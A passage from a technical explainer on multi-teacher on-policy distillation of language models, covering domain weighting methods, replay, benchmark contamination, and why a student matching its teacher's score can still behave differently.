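| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |

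The first round produced most of the improvement, an average of 8.1 points per benchmark compared with 1.2 in the second. The largest gains in the second round were in web search and terminal use, where the teachers hadn't changed. The office-work teacher was new, but the GDPval score stayed the same. So some of the second-round gain probably came from further training rather than better teachers. A run that continued with the old teachers would have separated the two effects.

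On LiveCodeBench, the student scored 90.0 after the first round, matching the reasoning teacher, which was the teacher it had at the time. The coding teacher, which scored 92.4, joined for the second round, and the student's score fell to 89.0. NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point on such tests as noise, so the student may not have got worse, but it showed no gain from the stronger teacher.

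The smallest gain is on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA attributes this to how the reasoning teacher gained its lead, by training on a large set of solutions from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student had not been trained on those solutions and rarely wrote anything like them, so the teacher had few chances to reward that kind of reasoning. The same limit made facts slow to transfer under reverse KL.

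A short warm-up, in which the student trains on the kind of text the teacher learned from, partly solves this problem. On GDPval, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 35.3 with distillation alone, and to 46.7 when the warm-up came first. On BrowseComp, the student scored 33.0 without the warm-up and 44.4 with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up added only 0.4 points. NVIDIA doesn't report scores after the warm-up but before distillation, so some of the gain on GDPval and BrowseComp may come from the warm-up itself.

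NVIDIA also used tests to improve the teachers. After each round of training the chat teacher, its engineers ran internal chat benchmarks and collected data to address the weaknesses they found. For the coding teacher, they dropped every problem that the reasoning teacher had solved in all eight attempts, which left about 3,500 problems. According to the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide, the specialist teachers aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the two rounds to find out which changes mattered.

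### Why one domain falls behind

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) used public models small enough to retrain many times to study merging specialists. They made three teachers from one 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 model, for mathematics, code and instruction following, and distilled all three into a fresh copy of that model. Each prompt went to the right teacher, but the student closed only 35.6% of the gap.

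They first distilled each teacher into its own student to diagnose the weakness. If that student also fails, the teacher is hard to learn from. If it succeeds, the weakness comes from combining the teachers.

| | Start | Separate students | One student, plain method | One student, Open-MOPD | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.95 | 23.15 | 21.26 | 22.42 | 24.24 |
| Code | 17.60 | 21.71 | 19.26 | 21.73 | 21.73 |
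| Instruction following | 41.46 | 49.80 | 43.64 | 49.58 | 51.08 |
| Average | 25.67 | 31.55 | 28.05 | 31.24 | 32.35 |

The separate students nearly matched their teachers, so the problem came from combining them. The largest drop was in instruction following, where the combined student scored 6.16 points below the separate one, compared with 1.89 points in mathematics.

Conflict between the teachers might have been holding the student back. To test for this, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score every token the student wrote and took the difference between the highest and lowest log-probability. The average difference was 0.126, which means the highest probability a teacher gave a token was typically about 1.13 times the lowest. Only 0.62% of tokens had a difference above 1. Removing the most disputed tokens from training, or replacing the assigned teacher's target with an average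 of all three wherever they roughly agreed, lowered the total score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Drops that small could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that conflict was holding the student back.

The explanation they settled on is much simpler. The loss is an average over tokens, so a domain with longer answers has more influence. If domain $d$ has $n_d$ prompts and an average response length of $L_d$, its share of the tokens is

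$$s_d = \frac{n_d L_d}{\sum_j n_j L_j}.$$

Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its responses averaged 409 tokens while those in mathematics and code averaged about 10,500. Correcting this through sampling would take dozens of times as many instruction prompts and leave little room for the other domains. Open-MOPD instead multiplies each domain's loss by $\frac{1/3}{s_d}$, where $s_d$ is the domain's share of the tokens. The weight is about 0.7 for mathematics and for code and 33 for instruction following, so each domain counts for a third of the total.

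Giving each domain an equal share of tokens doesn't keep the domains' influence on training equal, because the mismatch between student and teacher shrinks faster in some domains than in others. Gao and colleagues estimate that, with token shares fixed at a third, instruction following's share of the total training signal fell from 49% to about 9% within 25 steps. Their second change multiplies each domain's weight by $m_d/\bar m$, where $m_d$ is the average size of the teacher's token scores in that domain and $\bar m$ is the mean over the three. This doesn't undo the drift, since it gives more weight to domains where the student still differs a lot from its teacher, on the assumption that the student has more left to learn there. When they tried the opposite rule, the weight on instruction following more than tripled as that domain converged, and training collapsed at step 74.

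The third change corrects outdated scores. To save time, many systems generate one large batch of rollouts and make several updates from it. The on-policy score depends partly on the student's own probabilities, which change after the first update. Open-MOPD recalculates the student's part before every update and keeps the teacher's part, which hasn't changed. The recalculation added no measurable time.

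With all three changes, the share of the gap closed rose from 35.6% to 83.4%. However, the final recipe also used a larger batch of rollouts with four updates per batch. With those same batch settings, the plain method scored 29.28 and closed 54% of the gap, so a fair comparison for the three changes is 54% against 83%. All of these figures come from single runs of one student model.

The evidence is strongest for balancing the tokens, which raised the instruction-following score by 3.9 points and barely affected the other domains, as expected from the diagnosis. The evidence for following the mismatch is less convincing. That rule cut instruction following's share of the tokens from a third to about 17%, but the instruction-following score rose by 2 points. Code received more than half of the weight, and its score fell slightly. The 2-point rise may be chance, because the two instruction-following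 tests allow only one attempt at each prompt, and by Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of a change in their average is about 1.5 points.

### Mismatch with the teacher and lack of ability

In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to that rule because a student can differ from its teacher without being worse. If the student begins its final step with "So" and the teacher prefers "Therefore", the token scores show a mismatch even when both solve the same problems. Giving this domain extra weight then wastes training on differences in wording.

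Their method, CA-MOPD, sets the weights by measured success instead. It uses verifiers, programs that check an answer or run the code, to score both models. Before training, the teacher answers 256 prompts in each domain four times each, which gives a fixed reference $T$. During training, the program keeps a running average $C$ of the student's verifier scores on the rollouts it is already generating. The domain's weight depends on how much of the original gap remains:

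$$f = \frac{\max(T-C,\,0)}{\max(T-C_0,\,0)},$$

where $C_0$ is the student's score at the start. If the teacher scores 60 and the student has risen from 50 to 57, then $f = 3/10$. The program keeps $f$ between 0.05 and 2, so no domain drops out completely. A separate guard raises the weight to at least 1 when the running average falls more than 2 points below its best value so far. The method keeps Open-MOPD's correction for response length.

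CA-MOPD also starts from a better student. Yang and colleagues subtracted the original model's parameters from those of each of the three specialists that Gao and colleagues had released, then added all three differences to the original model. This needs no training and raised the average score over six benchmarks from 24.92 to 31.48.

| Model | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Three specialists, each in its own domain | 31.10 |
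| Merged parameters, no distillation | 31.48 |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 31.36 |
| Open-MOPD | 31.39 |
| CA-MOPD from the original start | 31.53 |
| CA-MOPD from the merged start | 32.22 |

CA-MOPD's final student averages 0.86 points higher than the plain method's across six benchmarks, which is weak evidence that setting weights by measured ability works better. About 85% of the lead comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and IFBench, where the difference is 7 prompts out of 300 with one attempt at each. By Wang's rule of thumb, the two instruction-following tests alone give the difference between the averages a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the other four tests add to it. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so this standard error doesn't include variation between runs.

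The same specialists, with no further training, averaged 32.35 in Gao and colleagues' tests and 31.10 in Yang and colleagues', a 1.25-point difference that gives another sense of the uncertainty. Open-MOPD's advantage over the plain method also shrank to 0.03 points in Yang and colleagues' study. That study wasn't an exact repeat, because it trained on only 12 prompts per step, while Gao and colleagues' final recipe used 256 per update.

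It is also unclear how much of the 0.86 comes from the weights. The merged start accounts for 0.69 points of CA-MOPD's score, and Yang and colleagues don't state which start the plain method had. The most direct test changed only the weights. After 50 steps, ability-based weights scored 31.38 and mismatch-based weights scored 31.09. The ability-based version was better at code and instruction following but worse on both mathematics tests.

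Their argument against using mismatch to measure ability is sound regardless of the true size of the benchmark lead. In the main run, the student's estimated ability was at or above the teacher's reference on 170 of 200 steps in mathematics, 80 in code and 129 in instruction following, while the token mismatch stayed above zero. These counts are approximate because the teacher's reference comes from the 256 set-aside prompts, while the student's running average comes from training prompts, which may be easier or harder.

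The running average is also noisy. Each step uses four prompts per domain, with four attempts at each. Under the U-shaped distribution that Wang found typical, chance alone moves a running average of such scores by about 4 points. The guard reacts to a drop of 2 points from the highest value so far, so it would often react when the student had not changed. It raised the weight on mathematics on 172 of the 200 steps. Averaging over more prompts, or reacting only to drops larger than the expected error, would make the guard more selective.

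Giving a domain more weight doesn't guarantee improvement either. Code had the largest share of the weighted tokens, 40%, but its score fell 1.08 points from the merged starting model's score.

### Choosing the next training mix automatically

ReAD, the method that Cheng and colleagues developed after measuring spillover in their capability transfer matrix, decides how much training each of eight capabilities receives. Its goal is a good score on a particular task within a fixed budget of tokens. It works in a loop:

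1. A small network reads a description of the task and a few examples, then gives each capability $c$ a weight $r_c$ for how much the task needs it. The weights add up to 1.
2. The program generates prompts for each capability in the proportions of the current mix. The teacher answers them, and the student trains on the answers.
3. The program runs a small monitoring suite and records the change $\Delta s_c$ in each capability.
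4. It calculates a reward that counts useful gains and subtracts penalties for regressions and for tokens spent.
5. It predicts the reward of several candidate mixes, picks the next one and returns to the second step.

There are 20 rounds of this loop, so with a budget of 150 million tokens each round uses 7.5 million.

To teach the network in the first step what tasks need, Cheng and colleagues ran many short trial distillations on other tasks and recorded how each one changed the student's capabilities and its score on the task. They trained the network to choose weights $r_c$ for which $\sum_c r_c\,\Delta s_c$ predicts the change in the task score. This took 3.79 GPU-hours, and they reuse the same network for every later task.

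The reward in the fourth step is

$$R = \sum_c r_c\,\Delta s_c \;-\; \beta\sum_{c\in E} r_c\max(-\Delta s_c,\,0)\;-\;\lambda\,\text{cost},$$

where $E$ contains the capabilities the task needs most, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the size of the penalties. Suppose a task needs mathematics with weight 0.6 and code with weight 0.4. One mix raises mathematics by 2 points and lowers code by 1, so the first sum is 0.8. Another raises mathematics by 1 point and leaves code alone, for a sum of 0.6. With $\beta=1$, the first mix loses another 0.4 for the fall in code and ends at 0.4, so the second mix gets the higher reward. A fall in a capability outside $E$ counts only through the first sum, and if its weight is zero it costs nothing.

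To choose the next mix, the program trains several small networks to predict $R$ from the student's current scores, the remaining budget and a proposed mix. It ranks each candidate by the average of the networks' predictions plus a multiple of their spread. Suppose the predictions average 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 for one mix, and 0.4 with a spread of 0.3 for another. If the multiple is 1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.7. The program tries the second mix because it might be much better, and the result improves later predictions either way.

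Cheng and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of choosing the mix, using the same prompt generator and budget.

| How the mix is chosen | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60.94 | 64.73 |
| Fixed shares based on what the task needs | 61.71 | 65.52 |
| Fixed shares from a grid search | 61.88 | 65.81 |
| Best predicted next step, ignoring uncertainty | 62.03 | 66.01 |
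| ReAD | 63.04 | 67.21 |

At 150 million tokens, ReAD scored 67.21 and the uniform mix 64.73. Setting fixed shares according to the task's needs produced about a third of that 2.48-point gain, and adjusting the mix during training produced the rest. Each score is an average over three runs, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.26 points, so variation between runs can't explain the gain. The online loop made training take 5.63% longer.

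Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they calculate the scores, so it is less clear what the scores measure. The plain average of the eight capability scores for ReAD's student is 50.06, not 67.21. If the calculation weights each capability by the network's estimate of what the task needs, it would favour methods that train towards that estimate. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can fail if the estimate is wrong or if the monitoring suite omits something the task depends on.

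### Restoring earlier skills when their teachers are gone

When a test shows that the student has lost a skill, the obvious remedy is to distill from that skill's teacher again, but the developer may no longer have that teacher. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) tested a substitute. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in separate stages scored an average of 6.2 points lower across 14 benchmarks than a student that learned all five together.

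With replay, each stage includes some prompts from earlier domains, and the student from the end of the previous stage acts as the teacher for them. Seven replay steps per earlier domain in every stage recovered 5.8 of the 6.2 points. Storing a copy of the student after every stage and distilling from all the copies at the end recovered 5.9, a difference within the error. Replay takes 70 extra steps over five stages ($7\times(1+2+3+4)$) and would take 315 over ten, because each new domain adds another to replay. The student also scored lower in the newest domain with seven steps per earlier domain than with a smaller replay budget shared among all earlier domains.

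Qiu also merged the specialists' parameters in two ways with a method called TIES, without any distillation. Both merged models scored higher on average than every distilled student, including the one that learned all domains together. But the model merged one stage at a time gave safe responses to only 19.6% of the harmful requests in a safety test. Merging takes little enough compute to try before any of the methods above, provided the developer then checks each capability separately. Qiu's specialists all came from the same student and had changed its parameters very little, which is the most favourable case for merging.

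### Training only on the problems the student fails

Another response to a weak score is to train on the problems the student failed. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. From 8,000 mathematics problems, they kept the 1,034 that the student solved in at most 75% of its attempts, and trained on 904 of them.

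The student's score fell in all eight configurations they tried. Three trained all the student's parameters, one with forward KL and two with reverse KL in different software. Two kept the student's parameters fixed and trained a short artificial prefix placed before the problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 6.7 to 13.3 points in these five. The other three trained small adjustments to the student's internal activations, one with forward KL, one with reinforcement learning without a teacher, and one by imitating written solutions directly.

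If each configuration were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all eight scores would move in the same direction only 0.8% of the time. That figure assumes the results are independent, but the configurations share one student, and most share the same 30 test problems. Two of the eight didn't use on-policy distillation, and the figure for the other six is 3%.

The size of any harm is very uncertain. One configuration, repeated with three random seeds, changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The starting student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three tests. On AIME 2025, two of the fully trained students each solved one more problem than the starting student. The results therefore support the conclusion that this kind of training doesn't reliably help, but they don't establish that it does harm.

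To check that their software worked, the researchers used the same reverse-KL program to distil a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 0.5-billion-parameter one, on ordinary school-level word problems from GSM8K. Accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose from 43.6% to 48.2% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 2.0 to 7.4 points). This rules out a broken program, but it doesn't show that selecting failed problems caused the other results, because the student, teacher, difficulty and test also changed. The researchers didn't train the original Qwen3 student on an unselected sample of the 8,000 problems, which would test the effect of selection.

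Their explanation is that the teacher scores each token given what the student has already written. When a student fails a problem, much of its response follows a mistake. After a wrong step, the teacher's most probable next token is often one that continues the wrong argument, so the student learns to continue it more fluently. The KL fell throughout training while test accuracy also fell, which fits this account.

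The account is incomplete, though, because the teacher also scores the token where the mistake begins, when the text before it is still correct. In the ice cube example, those tokens received the heaviest penalties. But Li and colleagues found that a teacher's advantage nearly disappears after 16,000 tokens of student text, which suggests that a few such penalties often don't outweigh thousands of scores on the text that follows. The students here could write up to 16,384 tokens per response in the runs that trained all their parameters.

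A developer who finds a weak domain can therefore give more weight to the whole domain, including problems the student usually solves. When the student almost never succeeds, it is better to first train it on text the teacher wrote, as in NVIDIA's warm-up, because that text contains correct reasoning from beginning to end.

Failures are also worth confirming, because a test's settings can change the score. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, the unchanged student scored zero because it never reached an answer within the 2,000-token limit. In another test, the same checkpoint showed a gain of 11.7 points when the grading program accepted the last number in a response, but 0.8 points when it required a marked answer.

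### Tests that steer the training

Once a test influences training, its score is no longer independent evidence of the student's ability. Choosing training mixes by their test scores carries the same risks as choosing checkpoints by their scores. Some of the apparent gains are luck, and others hold only for questions in that test's style. Both risks arise in each of ReAD's 20 rounds.

Cheng and colleagues use 10% of each benchmark's non-test data to describe the task, monitor training and choose the training mix, and they keep the held-out questions for the final report. This, like any split of a single benchmark, guards against lucky scores better than against training that suits the benchmark's style.

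In CA-MOPD, the 256 prompts per domain that set the teacher's reference never appear in training, and the six final benchmarks don't influence the weights. The running average that influences the weights comes from the training prompts, so it can rise because the student has adapted to those prompts. Open-MOPD calculates its weights from token counts and mismatch, without using test scores during a run. But Gao and colleagues judged each of their three changes on the same six benchmarks they used for the final result, which tends to make the chosen combination look better than it would on new benchmarks.

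The public version of NVIDIA's recipe sets aside the last 100 examples of each training file for validation. These examples can reveal memorised answers, but they come from the same source as the training data. NVIDIA also designed its office-work teacher for the types of task in GDPval. The student's rise from 28.9 to 46.7 is therefore good evidence that it learned to do those types of task, but weaker evidence that it improved at other kinds of office work.

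The best check is a benchmark that was not used in the design. Cheng and colleagues tested ReAD on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. None of their eight capabilities covers this. At 150 million tokens, ReAD's student refused 11.8% of the harmless requests and 81.6% of the harmful ones, while the best results from the single-capability methods were 13.1% and 79.0%.

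## Why an equal score does not mean equal behaviour

A student can match its teacher's score and still give different answers. Suppose both score 80% on a test of 100 questions. If they fail the same 20 questions, the student succeeds wherever the teacher does. If none of their failures overlap, the student fails 20 of the 80 questions that the teacher gets right, so replacing the teacher with the student would break a quarter of the tasks that used to work.

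If the teacher scores $t$ and the student scores $s$, the share of questions on which exactly one of them succeeds can be anywhere from $|t-s|$ to the smaller of $t+s$ and $2-t-s$. If their successes are independent, the expected share is $t(1-s)+s(1-t)$, which is 32% when both models score 80%.

Models with high scores have less room to differ. Two models that each score 95% can differ on at most 10% of the questions, but this may only mean that the test is too easy to separate them. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because scores have saturated, with the best at 95.45% (Vals AI, *GPQA Diamond*, 2026). Agreement between the student and teacher is more informative on questions hard enough for the teacher to fail some of them.

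### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to measure the difference in behaviour is to count the questions that only the teacher gets right and those that only the student gets right, as in a paired comparison of two checkpoints. Equal scores mean only that these two counts are equal, and both can be large.

A second measure is agreement on answers, whether right or wrong. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, define it for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. With $q_i$ for the teacher's probabilities on question $i$ and $p_i$ for the student's,

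$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a q_i(a) = \arg\max_a p_i(a)\right],$$

which is the share of questions where both models have the same top answer. On a multiple-choice test, two models can fail the same question with different wrong answers, so agreement can be low even when there are no per-question changes in who succeeds.

Their other measure is the distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities, calculated as the forward KL averaged over the questions. This distance can be larger when the answers agree than when they differ. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.51, their answers agree, but the forward KL is 0.62. If the teacher gives "yes" 0.6 and the student gives it 0.4, their answers differ, but the forward KL is 0.08.

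When models sample their answers, the teacher can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it has an 80% chance of solving each question, two attempts will have different outcomes on 32% of the questions, on average. Developers should therefore measure how often the teacher's own results differ between attempts before they attribute a difference between teacher and student to distillation. They can also compare the two models' success rates on each question, with enough attempts to keep the sampling error small.

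How often two models agree also depends on their accuracy. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models that score 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of questions, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. As a control, they train another student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the original student does, the agreement comes from the models' general accuracy rather than from imitation.

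### Students that improve without matching their teachers

Stanton and colleagues mostly studied image classifiers. In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as its teacher and learned to sort small photographs into 100 categories. With the smallest training set, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it did not copy the teacher exactly. As the researchers added artificial images, the student agreed with the teacher more often, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

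When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than any student, the students that agreed with it more closely were also slightly more accurate. But agreement stayed well short of complete. With a five-network teacher, the best training method tried reached 86% agreement on new images, and the control students often came close to the real students' figure.

Some of the students had the same architecture as their teachers, so they were large enough to copy them. In a simpler experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. It reached nearly 100% when the researchers set its initial parameters three eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's, so a near-perfect copy was possible even though ordinary training didn't produce one.

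This may be less of a problem when the teacher is a specialist that started as a copy of the student. The parameters of Qiu's specialists, for example, differed very little from the student's, so the student nearly matched them from the start. A small student that learns from a large model of another family does not start this close to its teacher.

Later studies disagree about whether closer agreement with the teacher makes a better student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between agreement on new data and the gain from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation in language models. Some of the difference probably comes from how agreement was measured. The second study compared the wording and meaning of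 whole responses, and two models can reason to the same correct answer in different words. *Knowledge Distillation: The Functional Perspective* used four kinds of control and found that students resembled their teachers significantly in two of three architectures, but less than expected.

### Students that imitate style

Human raters can miss large differences between student and teacher. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers on 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

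The researchers also tested the students on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13B student | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Broad imitation widened the score gap between the 13-billion-parameter student and ChatGPT, while training on 6,000 examples in the style of the test closed 64% of the gap. Answer format may explain part of both changes, because the test accepts only exact matches, which penalises chatty answers and favours a student trained on short ones. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

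The students had learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student with the most training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one, and GPT-4 followed the same pattern as a judge.

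Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation adds little to a model's knowledge, coding or problem solving. This no longer holds for problem solving. Developers now start with stronger students, train them on long worked reasoning instead of chat, and have the teacher score the students' own rollouts. Hugging Face's 4-billion-parameter student gained more than 39 points on AIME 2025 this way. The conclusion about knowledge has held up better. Tang and Yang's student learned almost none of its teacher's recent facts, and He and colleagues' distilled students recalled facts less well than a student trained on ordinary text.

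### Distilled code models

*A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) tested whether students with nearly the same accuracy as their teachers also behave like them. The teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two 2020 models that read code and assign it a label. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters and takes up 476 MB, and one of the three distillation methods shrinks it to 3 MB.

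The models did two tasks. In clone detection, they decided whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In vulnerability prediction, they decided whether a C function has a security flaw. Teachers scored about 97% on clone detection but only 61 to 62% on vulnerability prediction, where every student came within 2.5 points of its teacher.

The researchers call their set of tests MetaCompress, after metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks relations between outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels the sentiment of a sentence. The label should stay the same when "The movie is good" becomes "The movie is excellent". MetaCompress gives the teacher and the student the same input and compares their outputs.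 The table shows how often the students failed three of its four tests. The fourth concerns calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

| A student fails the test if | Clone detection | Vulnerability prediction |
|---|---|---|
| its label differs from the teacher's | 3–7% | 29–36% |
| the forward KL is above 0.5 | 3–19% | 0–31% |
| the teacher is at least 90% sure, and the student disagrees or is less than 90% sure | 3–4% | 43–62% |

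The paper's headline figure of 62% comes from the last test, on a single GraphCodeBERT student. This student's labels differed from its teacher's on 36% of functions. The 62% is higher because the student also failed the test if it agreed with its teacher but was only 89% sure.

That 36% is still large compared with the 1.5-point gap in accuracy (60.8% for the teacher and 59.3% for the student). With only two possible labels, one model must be right wherever they differ. So the teacher alone was right on about 19% of functions and the student alone on about 17%. The student misclassified about 31% of the functions that its teacher classified correctly.

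The tests can also give conflicting results. One CodeBERT student gave a different label from its teacher on 29% of functions but never exceeded the KL limit. The teacher never gave any label a very high probability, so small changes in probability could change the label.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement distillation caused. Awal and colleagues don't report how often two teachers disagree when their training differs only in the random seed. On a task where the teacher is right only 61% of the time, retraining it would probably change many labels too. Comparing the results with those of a student of an unrelated teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would help answer this.

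A separate experiment changed the code without changing what it does, mostly by renaming variables. For each program that a model classified correctly, attack software searched for new names that would make the model change its label. The largest relative difference was in clone detection with CodeBERT, where one attack succeeded on 16.9% of programs against the teacher and 48.6% against a student. The abstract describes a performance drop "up to 285% greater" for students, but by these figures the drop is about 2.9 times as large, or 188% greater.

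Renaming attacks succeeded more often against the student than against its teacher in 20 of 24 comparisons. But in vulnerability prediction with GraphCodeBERT, teachers and students were almost equally fragile. Attacks succeeded at least 79% of the time against both, so a student can be as robust as its teacher and still be unreliable.

These results show that accuracy can hide large changes in behaviour, but the percentages may not apply to current student models. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT choose labels rather than write text, and few developers now shrink a language model to less than a hundredth of its size.

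### When the training text contains the test

A student can also match its teacher's score because its training data included test questions, a problem called contamination. Suppose a student can solve 70% of a test's questions by itself but has memorised the answers to a random third of them. It scores $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times 0.7 = 0.8$, the same as a teacher that can solve 80% without memorised answers. On new questions, the student would score 10 points lower than the teacher.

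The test questions may have been in the text the student was trained on before distillation, or they may enter through the distillation prompts or the teacher's answers. If they were in that earlier text, the student's starting score is too high, and distillation seems to add less than it does.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to find leaked test questions. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to write other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. Of four recent models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had by far the most leaks. It reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. On the same three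 tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0.8% and 0%.

Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first place among the four models to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This rule can be too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, but only the 20% of questions that it didn't reproduce could count towards the new score. It solved about 87% of those, which is close to its original score. Either it can solve most such problems without having seen them, or it had seen the remaining questions too and didn't write them out. The leaks show that ERNIE's scores are unreliable, but they don't show how much lower its true ability is.

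Rephrased questions are harder to find. According to the model-ranking company Arena, developers usually look for shared strings of words or text with a similar vector representation, and paraphrased or translated questions can get past both checks.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) tests for contamination by adding other examples from a dataset to the prompt and measuring whether the model becomes more confident about the text of the example that follows. The added examples usually raise the model's confidence if the dataset is new to it, but can lower it by disrupting recall if the model has memorised the dataset. A developer can run this test on the starting student before choosing benchmarks.

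Another check is to change the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. In distillation, the student's drop can be compared with the teacher's, since both face the same change in difficulty. If the teacher loses 5 points on the altered tasks and the student loses 15, their equal scores on the original test were misleading.

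### The retention assumption and off-metric loss

In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues that developers should report what a student has lost as well as what it has kept. This position paper presents arguments and earlier findings but no new experiments.

Its target is what Wang calls the retention assumption. With $m$ for the main benchmark score, $T$ for the teacher, $S$ for the student and $c$ for some other capability that matters in use, the assumption is

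$$m(S)\approx m(T)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; c(S)\approx c(T).$$

An equal score doesn't imply equal behaviour on $c$, because neither training nor the benchmark has to involve $c$. Wang compares distillation to a projection, like a shadow that preserves an object's outline but not its depth, so objects with different shapes can cast the same shadow.

An off-metric loss is a difference between student and teacher that the main benchmark doesn't measure. Wang defines it as

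$$\Delta_c(T,S;\mathcal{D}_c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\Big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs where the capability matters, $\phi_c$ is a measurable property of a model's response to input $x$, and $d_c$ is the distance between the two models' values of $\phi_c$. The formula averages that distance over the inputs.

Suppose an assistant answers questions from a company's documents and cites a passage for each answer. The main benchmark counts correct answers, but users also need the passage to support the answer. $\mathcal{D}_c$ could be 100 questions for which several documents look relevant. Let $\phi_c$ be 1 if the cited passage supports the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d_c$ be the absolute difference between the teacher's and student's values. Suppose both models cite a supporting passage on 65 questions, only the teacher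 does on 25, only the student does on 5, and neither does on the other 5. The off-metric loss is then $30/100 = 0.30$.

The word "loss" is misleading here because the 0.30 includes the five questions on which the student did better. Reporting the 25 and the 5 separately avoids this problem. The formula also gives a value above zero for two runs of the same teacher if the teacher samples its answers, so the developer should measure that value first.

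Wang proposes that papers on distillation include a Distillation Loss Statement with eight entries. The table shows a completed statement for the GraphCodeBERT student that had the 62% failure rate. The figures come from Awal and colleagues, but the intended use and the judgements in the last two rows are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Flagging possible security flaws on a programmer's laptop |
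| Primary metric | Accuracy: teacher 60.8%, student 59.3% |
| Critical off-metric capabilities | Keeping the teacher's confident verdicts; giving the same verdict when variable names change |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's probabilities for each label |
| Stress distributions | Functions on which the teacher is at least 90% sure; functions with renamed variables |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | 62% of confident verdicts not preserved; renaming attacks succeed on 80–86% of functions (teacher: 80–84%); other programming languages not tested |
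| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Lower confidence is acceptable if a person reviews each warning |
| Deployment implication | Suitable for suggesting code to review, but not for declaring code safe |

Accuracy alone would give no reason to treat the two models differently. The teacher is nearly as easy to fool as the student, so going back to the teacher wouldn't solve that problem.

### Objections to reporting losses

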